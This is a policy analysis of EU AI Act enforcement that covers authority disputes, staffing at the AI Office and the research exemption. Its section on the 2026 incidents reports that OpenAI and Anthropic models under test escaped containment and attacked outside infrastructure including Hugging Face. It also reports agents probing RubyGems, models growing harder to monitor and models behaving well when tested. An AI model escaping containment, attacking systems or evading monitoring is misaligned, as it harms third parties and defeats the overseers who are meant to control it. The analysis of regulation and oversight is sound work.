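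This procedure is fairly strong against a dangerous product, because one determined authority can trigger restrictions in 27 countries, but it does much less about a dangerous model. The whole EU could ban the Milan firm's tool while a competitor in Turin kept selling a similar one with the same flaw. The notification must identify the system's origin and supply chain, so the Commission should at least learn from it which model was involved.

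For many regulated products, such as medical devices, the procedures in the product's own law replace those in Articles 79 to 83 if they give equivalent protection.

### Both sides claim the case

The AI Office and a national authority could both believe they are responsible for the same system. Suppose a cloud company owns 45% of an AI laboratory and sells an office assistant built on the laboratory's model. If the cloud company controls the laboratory, the two may form one undertaking, in which case the AI Office is responsible for the assistant. If the cloud company is only a large investor, national authorities are responsible. Which case applies may depend on voting rights and side agreements that neither authority has seen.

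A symptom checker raises a similar problem because the laboratory may describe it as a wellness assistant, while a national regulator considers it a medical device and therefore an exception to the Office's competence.

Article 75 sets no procedure or deadline for settling such disputes. The two sides have a general duty to cooperate and can discuss the case in the AI Board, but the Board's opinion would not bind either of them. A paragraph that the Omnibus left unchanged requires national authorities to work with the Office when they suspect non-compliance in a general-purpose system that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, but it does not specify who leads.

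The safeguard procedure could settle indirectly which authority is competent. If a national authority banned the office assistant, the Commission could find the ban contrary to EU law because the assistant was under the Office's exclusive supervision. It would have to decide within six months. But the Commission would be ruling on the limits of its own power, and the procedure starts only after a national authority has imposed a ban. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision, and a case there can easily take more than a year.

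A company can exploit the uncertainty by telling each authority that the other is responsible. Even so, an overlap is probably the safer kind of conflict, because at least two authorities are looking at the warning.

### Each side waits for the other

In the Milan case, the Italian authority might see the model as the real cause and ask the Commission to act. The AI Office might answer that a competent firm would have filtered out hidden text, or might not answer at all. Each could reasonably argue that the other should act.

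Once the Italian authority has sufficient reason to see a risk in the tool, it must evaluate the tool, regardless of what the Commission does. The Commission, however, can choose whether to use its powers over the model, even after a request under Article 88(2). Nobody has a deadline for deciding whether to examine the model unless the scientific panel sends an alert.

For the laboratory's own chatbot, the four-month deadline at least forces an answer, but the French authority could not restrict the chatbot under the AI Act while it waited, because the Office's competence is exclusive. The GDPR, which also gives one authority the lead in cross-border cases, lets other authorities take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months. Article 75 of the AI Act contains no such exception. Adding one could expose a laboratory to 27 different emergency orders in a week, but allowing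 only a single short order that lapsed once the Office had decided would avoid most of that problem.

A deadline for requests about models would be simpler still. If the Office can assess an alert from the scientific panel in two weeks, it could presumably tell a national authority within a month whether it will investigate a model, even if the investigation itself takes longer.

### Which countries are ready

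Each country needs an authority to start these procedures. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how member states designated their authorities, found that most were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. Many had not announced a choice or had not yet put it into law. The existing draft plans tended to split market surveillance among several bodies, so even a prepared country may first have to work out which regulator should handle a warning.

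Marcelin reported eight listed contact points for March 2026, the most recent EU-wide count. The total has probably risen since. The Future of Life Institute keeps a country-by-country overview, which it still called a work in progress in its 17 June 2026 update.

On 6 August 2026, four days after the AI Office's new powers took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor and had no national route for complaints. Danes could complain to the AI Office about a laboratory's own chatbot, but they had no obvious place in Denmark to take a complaint about a local company's product.

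A designated authority may also lack the staff to do the work. The March count covers contact points and does not include inspectors. Article 70 of the Act requires governments to give their authorities enough money and qualified people, and to report to the Commission every two years on whether they have done so.

The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may open an infringement procedure against a government that misses its deadline. The procedure can end before the Court of Justice, but that usually takes years.

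The formal request with the four-month deadline must go through a country's contact point. An authority in a country without one can still write to the AI Office informally, but it cannot insist on a reply by a given date. If a country has no authority, nobody there can ban a dangerous product under the Act or ask the Commission to examine the model behind it.

When a product is sold in several countries, another country's authority can partly fill the gap. If the Milan firm also sells its recruitment tool in Denmark, an uncontested Italian ban obliges the Danish authorities to restrict the tool as well. Denmark would still need an authority to impose the restriction, and it could not rely on a foreign ban for a product sold only to Danish employers.

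## The first test: the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

The first obvious case for using the Commission's powers over model providers became public eleven days before those powers took effect. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne* (Pană, 2026) covered OpenAI's disclosure on 22 July. By 31 July, Anthropic had disclosed that its AI had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), both companies had to admit that their software had attacked others without the companies planning it.

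These incidents fall under the Commission's authority because they concern models, not products that other companies built on them. They also combine two systemic risks on the Commission's list: loss of human control and offensive cyber operations. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* calls the Hugging Face case a real-world example of the risks the Act is meant to address. But the models were being tested and were not on sale, and it was unclear whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU.

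### From OpenAI's report to the first requests

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to both the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) cites an issue of Uuk's fortnightly newsletter as its source for this. Counting back from later issues dates that issue to around 28 July, so OpenAI probably reported the break-in before the Commission could fine it for staying silent. This is mildly encouraging, although OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret for long.

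Christoph notes that the AI Office could engage with OpenAI only informally until 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

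Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Commission asked how laboratories protect their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

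Other reports give later dates. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article by Zhang Ying about unreleased models and the law, reports that Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them at its midday briefing on 1 September. Both dates are for the confirmation, so the requests could still have been sent on 24 August. Virkkunen gave the often repeated figure of "more than 30" companies for the copyright questions, and the safety questions probably went to fewer.

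### Who received what in the autumn

It is harder to establish when OpenAI and Anthropic first received a formal request. In August Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she did not name them. She said the Commission had left out certain providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. OpenAI, which had already filed an incident report, could be one of those left out, but Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the August recipients.

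Virkkunen finally named the two companies in an interview that Inside IT reported on 12 October. She said the Commission had also sent binding requests to several Chinese firms, which suggests the requests were not only a reaction to the summer's incidents but also a general check on advanced models.

Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, states that the AI Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. On the same day, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She had given Euractiv almost the same topics in August.

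The Euronews report therefore probably describes the August requests, although some later articles give October as the start. It could also describe an individual letter sent to either company in September or early October.

A follow-up request then dealt directly with the incidents. The European Commission says the scientific panel contributed questions to this request after a special meeting on 9 October. The two companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, says the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

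The Commission must have sent the follow-up request between 9 October and 24 November, the date Uuk's newsletter described it. Stanciuc (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that requests with similar questions went out in October. The second half of October is the best guess. If the Commission had sent the follow-up before the Dublin speech, the panel would have had about three working days to write its questions.

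| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Press covers OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in | 0 |
| About 28 July | OpenAI's report to the AI Office is public (probable date) | 6 |
| 31 July | Press covers Anthropic's disclosure | 9 |
| 2 August | Commission's enforcement powers take effect | 11 |
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first formal requests | 33 |
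| 18 September | Commission's confirmation that OpenAI did not report another incident is public | 58 |
| 9 October | Scientific panel holds its special meeting | 79 |
| 12 October | Press reports that Virkkunen has named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients | 82 |
| Probably late October | Commission sends both companies the follow-up request | About 90–100 |
| 18 November | AI Board meets | 119 |
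| 23 November | Scientific panel holds its second regular meeting | 124 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings | 135 |

Bloomberg reported that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Headlines about an EU "investigation" are therefore only loosely accurate. As of early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation of either company's models, an order or any proceedings that could lead to a fine.

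On 4 December, 102 days had passed since the first formal requests. That is slow compared with the 67 days in which the Commission could plausibly take a case from an alert to an order. But the 67-day estimate is for a model that remains dangerous while it is on sale. These incidents were over by the time the Commission learned of them, so officials had less reason to act before they understood what had happened.

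### The incidents OpenAI did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not two cases involving its agents. On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of OpenAI agents targeting RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but said the company had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum.

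The researchers said that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

One could defend a narrow reading here, because a failed attempt or an agent leaving messages on someone's website looks more like a near miss than a serious incident.

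A similar doubt explains why Hennis and Herbosch disagree over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Even Herbosch and Bastians, who think it had to, warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports a duty to report, since its five-day deadline also covers cyberattacks that involve the model. But the Commission would still have to show that the break-in caused a harm listed in the Act.

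The follow-up request avoids this problem because it asks about all breaches of containment, so the Commission could learn about incidents that the companies had not considered serious enough to report. A company that leaves an incident out of its answer risks a fine for giving incomplete information, even if it had no duty to report the incident originally. But the Commission has to know enough to ask, and in the RubyGems case outside researchers took about four months to provide a public reason for asking.

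### Does the Act cover a model under test?

If the Commission opens proceedings, its main obstacle will probably be the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts the summer's tests outside the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that placed the Hugging Face breach in a "murky area for enforcement".

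Zhang makes the most detailed version of the argument by combining three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market. "Placing on the market" means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions seem to make release the condition for every duty in Chapter V, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Zhang says that OpenAI used the models in the Hugging Face case for internal research and never meant to release them. The Commission could perhaps classify such a model as a systemic risk, but it is uncertain whether a provider's duties would then apply.

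Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this view because the risk assessment it requires covers a model's "development", a term that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify also supports it, since that duty can arise during training.

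The Code of Practice goes further, because its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act and cannot extend it. If Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased model, a breach of the Code during the model's development is weak grounds for a fine.

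The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models may be more useful to it, since they define where one model ends and the next begins. Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with its main pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Further training by the same company, before or after release, normally counts as part of the same model's life. Zhang notes that laboratories rarely train a leading model from scratch and mostly improve existing ones.

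Suppose a company released a model in the EU in March 2026, trained it further and tested the improved version in July. Under the guidelines, the July test involves a model already on the market, so an exemption for testing before release would not cover it. If the company instead did a new pre-training run and tested the resulting model in July, the exemption probably would cover the test. The same accident could therefore fall inside or outside the Act depending on how the company made the model.

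This distinction could matter a great deal for the Hugging Face case. Tech Policy Press describes the agent as running on two OpenAI models. If one was already on the EU market, or descended from a model that was, the exemption would cover at most one of the two, and the Commission would have a much easier case, at least on this point.

The companies could argue that the guidelines bind the Commission but not the courts, and that a heavily retrained model with new abilities is hardly the same model. This objection has some force, because the reading that treats both versions as one model was probably meant to spare companies from redoing their paperwork after each update. A judge might hesitate to base large fines on it.

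The location of the victims also matters. If the break-ins exposed Europeans' personal data, the Commission could try to argue that the Act covers the tests, because it reads the Act as covering internal use that affects people's rights in the Union. That argument would be difficult to sustain, since the Commission's reading seems to concern what a company deliberately uses a model for, not what a model does by accident. Still, the follow-up question about effects on the EU may have a legal purpose as well as a factual one.

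Some lawyers might also argue that a test falls outside the development exemption once it leaves the laboratory and reaches another company's servers, but this is probably the weakest argument available to the Commission. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their tests contained.

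The separate exemption for science does not help the companies much either. It covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a company that sells models will find it hard to show that its research has no other purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) examined the exemptions for scientific research, product-oriented research and open source, and argued that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work.

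The Commission seems to have a good case if the models descended from released ones and a fairly poor one otherwise. Herbosch's conclusion that the Hugging Face incident was reportable deserves some weight, partly because the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists him as a member of the panel that advises the AI Office. Nobody can be confident of the outcome until a court rules, and the Commission might prefer not to test the question in its first case.

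The doubt affects some powers more than others. Both companies sell other models in the EU, so the Commission can ask them for information about how they assess and control risks in general, and their test procedures are part of that. A fine for poor containment during a test is much more exposed, because the Commission would have to name the duty that the company broke. An order to withdraw the model would be pointless if the company had never supplied it to anyone. (Virkkunen told her interviewers that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That would not have prevented either incident.)

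If the company later releases the model, the exemption protects it much less. As the provider, it must then have assessed the risks that stem from development, and an assessment that left out an escape would be difficult to call complete. The Commission could demand the assessment and order changes to the model or to the way the company tests the next version. This could help prevent another case, though it would come too late for the first victim.

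The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does not fill the gap. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law, but according to a study by Lena-Maria Böswald that Uuk summarises, it neither regulates how companies build or train models nor directly binds AI developers. American state laws have similar limits. Zhang notes that a new Illinois law names development as a trigger for regulation and that California counts the computing power used in retraining, but that the main disclosure duties in both states still begin with deployment.

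Parliament and the Council could resolve the issue by stating that the duties to assess risks and report incidents apply to internal tests of any model that meets the systemic-risk threshold. This would affect few universities, since very few could afford to train a model that large. Companies do need to run dangerous tests to find dangers, and they would object to the rule on those grounds. But they could still run these tests under a duty to keep them contained and to report any failure of containment.

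### What each body did

The AI Office handled nearly all of the response. It received OpenAI's report, read the documents the companies volunteered, sent formal requests and followed up on them. In early September, the Commission publicly warned AI companies to take incident reporting seriously. By mid-September, its officials were talking to OpenAI and other developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques, according to Euractiv.

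The scientific panel acted as an adviser. Its special meeting on 9 October covered loss of control, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen opened the meeting and told members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. The requests included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The later question about models becoming harder to monitor matches the meeting's agenda, so it may well have come from the panel.

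At the meeting on 23 November, the AI Office briefed the panel on its enforcement work, and members discussed what to work on first, including cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. They could also propose their own topics. None of this required the 31 votes or the written reasons that a qualified alert needs.

The informal route was reasonable because the AI Office already knew about the incidents. If the panel had sent a complete alert on 9 October, the Office would have had until 23 October to decide whether to act on it. It could have met that deadline just by sending the follow-up request, which it probably sent at about that time anyway. The Office would also have had to inform the AI Board, but it would not have had to carry out an evaluation or decide on fines.

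The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether alerts work. They do show that the panel can influence an inquiry without an alert if the Office wants its help. An alert matters more when the Office has overlooked a danger or would rather not pursue it. The RubyGems case was closer to that situation, because outsiders had published evidence and OpenAI had filed no report, but the Office was in touch with the company within a week.

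The AI Board has had no visible influence on the case. The Office did not need to consult it before sending the requests. Uuk's account of the Board's 18 November meeting mentions a review of technological developments and an exchange about market surveillance, but no opinion on the incidents or consultation about an evaluation. The Commission would have to consult the Board before testing one of the models.

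National AI authorities had even less to do, because the incidents involved models, which are outside their competence, and there was no product on a national market for them to restrict. Data protection and cybersecurity authorities could have had a role if an attack had reached personal data or an essential service in their country, but that depended on facts the Commission was still requesting in the autumn.

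About three months after the first disclosure, the Commission was still asking the companies whether the EU had been affected, which is perhaps the most worrying detail in the record. In an open letter to EU leaders, also described by Uuk, three civil society groups stated that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. If a European organisation was among the victims, its national authorities may have known something that the AI Office did not, or the reverse.

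### What caused the delay

Several things account for the 135 days between 22 July and 4 December, but divided authority explains few of those days. The first eleven are due to the start date of the Commission's powers. The companies had owed duties under the Act since August 2025, so if the powers had started earlier, the Office could have demanded answers as soon as it heard from OpenAI.

The AI Office seems to have spent the next 22 days, until it sent the first formal requests, on ordinary preparation. It had never drafted such requests before, and it had to prepare them for many companies at once in the middle of the August holidays. It might have written to OpenAI alone within a few days, but general questions also reached laboratories that had not yet disclosed anything.

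The Office probably spent most of the remaining 102 days finding out what had happened. OpenAI published its own technical report only on 26 August, two days after the requests went out. The RubyGems account followed in September, and each new disclosure gave the Office more to ask about. A second set of questions is normal in an inquiry of this kind, but asking for a full list of incidents in August would have saved time.

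The delay caused by legal doubt is harder to measure because officials can analyse the law while they wait for replies. Legal doubt did not stop the Commission from asking questions, but it may well be slowing the decision on whether to open formal proceedings, since the Commission will not want to lose its first major case under the Act. It has probably added weeks so far, but a court case about the research exemption could take years.

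The division of responsibilities could have caused delay only through the panel's involvement, since no national authority disputed the Commission's competence and the Board had nothing to approve. If the Office waited for the panel's contribution before sending its follow-up request, and sent it by the end of October, the wait after the special meeting was at most 22 days. The Office probably needed part of that time to read the earlier replies, and the panel's contribution improved its questions.

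A longer delay came before any EU body was involved. Zhang cites outside experts who found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual behaviour by the models during tests in May and June but had let the training continue. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. An employee worried in May could have used the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but the EU's protection against retaliation for reporting a breach of the Act did not begin until 2 August.

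## Staff, independence and political pressure at the AI Office

The AI Office handled almost all of the EU's response to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. How fast the EU acts on the next warning about a model will depend a good deal on how many staff the Office has and who above them has to agree.

### A directorate that also promotes AI

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* notes that the Office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy. Its staff answer to Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, through a director and a director-general.

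The department can probably send a routine letter to a provider by itself. A decision to withdraw a popular model or impose a large fine would more likely go to all 27 commissioners, who can decide by simple majority but usually look for consensus. Other departments, including the one responsible for trade, normally comment on the draft first.

The Office is also responsible for both applying the Act and promoting AI in Europe. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, of which "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" deal most directly with the Act. The other four cover robotics, innovation, health and AI for social purposes, and the Office supports programmes that encourage European companies to adopt AI. A week before the press covered OpenAI's disclosure, the Office published a report, with contributions from over 100 experts, on how the EU could become more competitive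 in the most advanced AI (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). The Office's Lead Scientific Adviser also works on both innovation and model testing.

### Political delay and political backing

Suppose the Office's testers confirm that a popular American model helps novices sabotage water plants. Officials who promote AI might point out that thousands of European companies use the model, and trade officials might fear American tariffs. Either group could accept the test result and still ask for one more test or a second legal opinion. The Act sets few deadlines for what follows an alert, so a month could pass without anyone breaking a rule.

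Some evidence suggests that such worries influence decisions in Brussels. According to Uuk's summary, a New York Times investigation from late September 2026, based on more than 20 interviews, found that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. It also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. But this evidence concerns new rules and the general timetable. No commissioner is publicly known to have held back a particular warning, though such a delay would rarely leave a public trace.

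The Office's role in promoting European AI may matter less than it first appears, because the companies behind the summer's incidents are American. An official who wants European laboratories to catch up has little reason to protect OpenAI. A warning about a model from Mistral, the French AI company, would be a harder test of the Office's independence.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that an order needs political backing. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the last week of July 2026, even though such fines had annoyed US President Donald Trump. The head of a small technical agency would probably find it harder to do that, and a company might be more tempted to ignore the agency's letters or appeal to someone above it.

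This argument is good once a commissioner wants to act, but it is much weaker when the commissioner would rather not have received the warning, which is when the delay would occur.

### How many people work on systemic risk

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). The Office apparently took about two years to reach that size. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply before the Commission's new powers took effect that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission's page about the Office, which mentions events of May 2026, still gives the total as "more than 125".

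Fewer than a third of the AI Office's staff work in the unit that would handle most warnings about the largest models. Stan put the unit at 36 people in July, and the New York Times put it at about 40 in September.

The AI Office is adding staff, but it is unclear how many of them will work on systemic risk. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI systems under supervision. McNeil gives a figure of 38 additional people at the end of July 2026, and Politis reports 40 new contract posts in two units. These figures probably overlap, so they should not be added together. The Omnibus gave the Office new work, such as supervising laboratories' own chatbots and AI on the largest platforms, and many of the recruits may spend their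 time on that.

| Number | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | Planned staff of the whole Office | May 2024 | Law Society of Ireland |
| 53 | Planned extra staff for centralised enforcement and the sandbox | November 2025 | Bertuzzi |
| More than 140 | Staff of the whole Office | Before August 2026 | Agence Europe |
| Over 40 | Staff of the AI Safety unit | Before August 2026 | Agence Europe |
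| 36 | Staff of the same unit | July 2026 | Stan |
| 38 | Additional staff for the Office | July 2026 | McNeil |
| 40 | New contract posts in two units | August 2026 | Politis |
| About 40 | Staff of the AI Safety unit | September 2026 | New York Times, in Uuk |

The safety unit can get help from elsewhere. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Office's parent department, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The Commission can also pay outside evaluators, but Christoph says the pool of people qualified to test the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. So a bigger budget for outside tests would not help much at first.

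### Two comparisons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest match for the safety unit, because its main work is also testing advanced models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) cites figures from the Center for Future Generations showing that AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. The comparison does not show either body's annual spending, because the £100 million was start-up money. It probably understates the gap in testing, since the AI Office also has to pay for innovation work and the rest of the Act.

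Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, told Transformer that the institute's founders had freed it from much of the usual government bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. However, AISI cannot fine a company or order a model off the market, so it needs fewer lawyers and case handlers than a regulator and can publish a finding without preparing to defend it in court.

As an enforcer, the AI Office has more in common with the Commission's Digital Services Act (DSA) teams. In a December 2024 article for European Business Review, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, noted that Virkkunen had promised these teams 200 staff by the end of 2025. He asked for more than 200 in the AI Office's compliance and safety units by the same date. The comparison is fair because it leaves out the units that promote AI. If the compliance unit were as large as the safety unit,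 they would together have about 80 people in 2026, or 40% of the DSA target.

The AI Office might need fewer staff than the DSA teams, because those teams supervise more than twenty very large services, while probably only around a dozen companies have systemic-risk models. On the other hand, the DSA teams started with years of experience in competition cases, as Christoph points out. The largest platforms also fund them through an annual supervision fee. Model providers pay no such fee under the AI Act, so each new post at the AI Office competes with other EU spending.

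The two groups work in the same department and could share more. Uuk summarises a study of ChatGPT by Lena-Maria Böswald, who recommends that the groups connect their risk assessments and develop a shared way of rating risks. That would need few new staff.

### The request for 160 supervisors

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, it judged the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same request in an open letter. (Transformer's 2025 article also mentions 160 staff, but there the number refers to the whole Office.)

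Christoph gives Pour Demain's conclusion without the calculation behind it, but a rough estimate can show whether 160 is plausible. Suppose a dozen companies each release two systemic-risk models a year, and four specialists need three months to check each one. That is 24 × 4 × 3 = 288 months of work, or about 29 people if each works ten months a year. If three more people follow each company full-time to deal with incidents, information requests and updates, the total is 65. This is already well above 40, and formal investigations, lawyers and research on new test methods could easily double it to 130. On these assumptions, 160 looks somewhat high but plausible, and a few more companies would justify it.

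If each additional official costs €150,000 a year, including support, 120 more would cost €18 million a year, roughly 0.01% of the EU's annual budget. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them. To grow from 40 to 160 by the end of 2030, the Office would have to add a net total of about 30 people a year, and it took two years to reach the size planned for its first day.

Governments are already negotiating the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), a group of entrepreneurs and scientists warns that whatever this budget leaves out will not exist before 2035. The group is asking for investment in European AI, but its warning also applies to funding for supervisors.

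AI Founders expects that, until the Office grows, it will enforce the rules selectively and mostly in response to complaints. A problem that nobody reports would then have little chance of getting the Office's attention.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 9 October 2026 Virkkunen said that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The EU reasons that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face huge fines and even bans, as summarised in Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

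Some of the sharpest criticism came from Voss, a member of Parliament who belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen and is considered her ally. He said that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology moving as fast as AI and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also said the Commission had neglected liability, meaning who pays when AI causes harm. Other members have proposed adding liability rules to the Act.

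Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, had complained earlier that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The complaint is perhaps a little unfair to the Office, since OpenAI reported the incident to it and the Commission had no enforcement powers at the time.

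Outside Parliament, Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), which quotes him, also reports doubts among legal experts about how far the EU's powers extend.

Virkkunen was defending the law, while Voss was mainly criticising the Commission's pace in using it. Both could be right about a model on the market, because the Commission has strong powers over such models but few staff. Virkkunen's claim is much weaker for a model that a company is still testing internally, because nobody knows whether a court would apply the Act to it.

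Industry groups want central enforcement but fewer rules. The trade associations CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope support moving some enforcement to the AI Office for the sake of consistency, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Moves to Strengthen AI Watchdog While Curbing Its Powers*. They criticised the wider Omnibus package as too timid because it left overlapping rules in place. The54's letter lists "Simplification over Suffocation" first among its five priorities. By contrast, Soares reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called that autumn for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea.

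The American government opposes international AI rules because it says they would hold back innovation, and Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". Virkkunen has kept seeking an agreement anyway. The EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. At a summit in early September, she argued that the United States was arriving at similar protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). After Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, the Commission renewed its push, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

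The Commission can enforce the Act without American consent but needs American cooperation for a global agreement. It might therefore postpone a confrontation with an American company while talks are going well, or it might want a successful case to show that its rules work. So far it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic while pursuing the agreement, so diplomacy has not prevented the mildest use of its powers. A withdrawal order would be a much stronger test of whether diplomacy limits enforcement.

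### Checking what companies report

In a November open letter to the European Council (the heads of the member states' governments), Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA want the Commission to go beyond further information requests and carry out evaluations and, where necessary, impose fines and remove models from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report about computing power and test results. Two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

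The Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers made a similar recommendation that month in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and to learn from near misses as well as failures.

The AI Office could verify a company's test results by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose a company submits 400 results, of which 40 are false. If the Office repeated 40 tests chosen at random, it would find at least one of the false results about 99% of the time. A small team could do this for many models if the company gave it the model version and test set-up used in the original tests. To check computing power, officials could compare the reported total with the company's chip records or cloud bills.

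Spot checks would not reveal a test that the company never ran, and they might miss a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. They would also leave unresolved whether the Act covers unreleased models. Still, spot checks are probably the most useful reform for their cost, because so much of the system relies on companies' own reports.

### A separate agency

Parliament's 2023 negotiating position on the Act would have made the AI Office more independent by making it an EU body with its own legal personality. Its director could have opened an investigation without the approval of a commissioner who also promotes AI.

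The EU's courts would limit what such an agency could do. Since the Meroni judgment of 1958, they have restricted how much discretion the EU institutions can hand to other bodies. In 2014 the Court of Justice allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban certain trades, partly because the law set precise conditions. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model where "necessary and appropriate", a much looser condition. Lawmakers would have to write narrower conditions or leave the final order to the Commission, and the second option would bring back the political delay at the last step.

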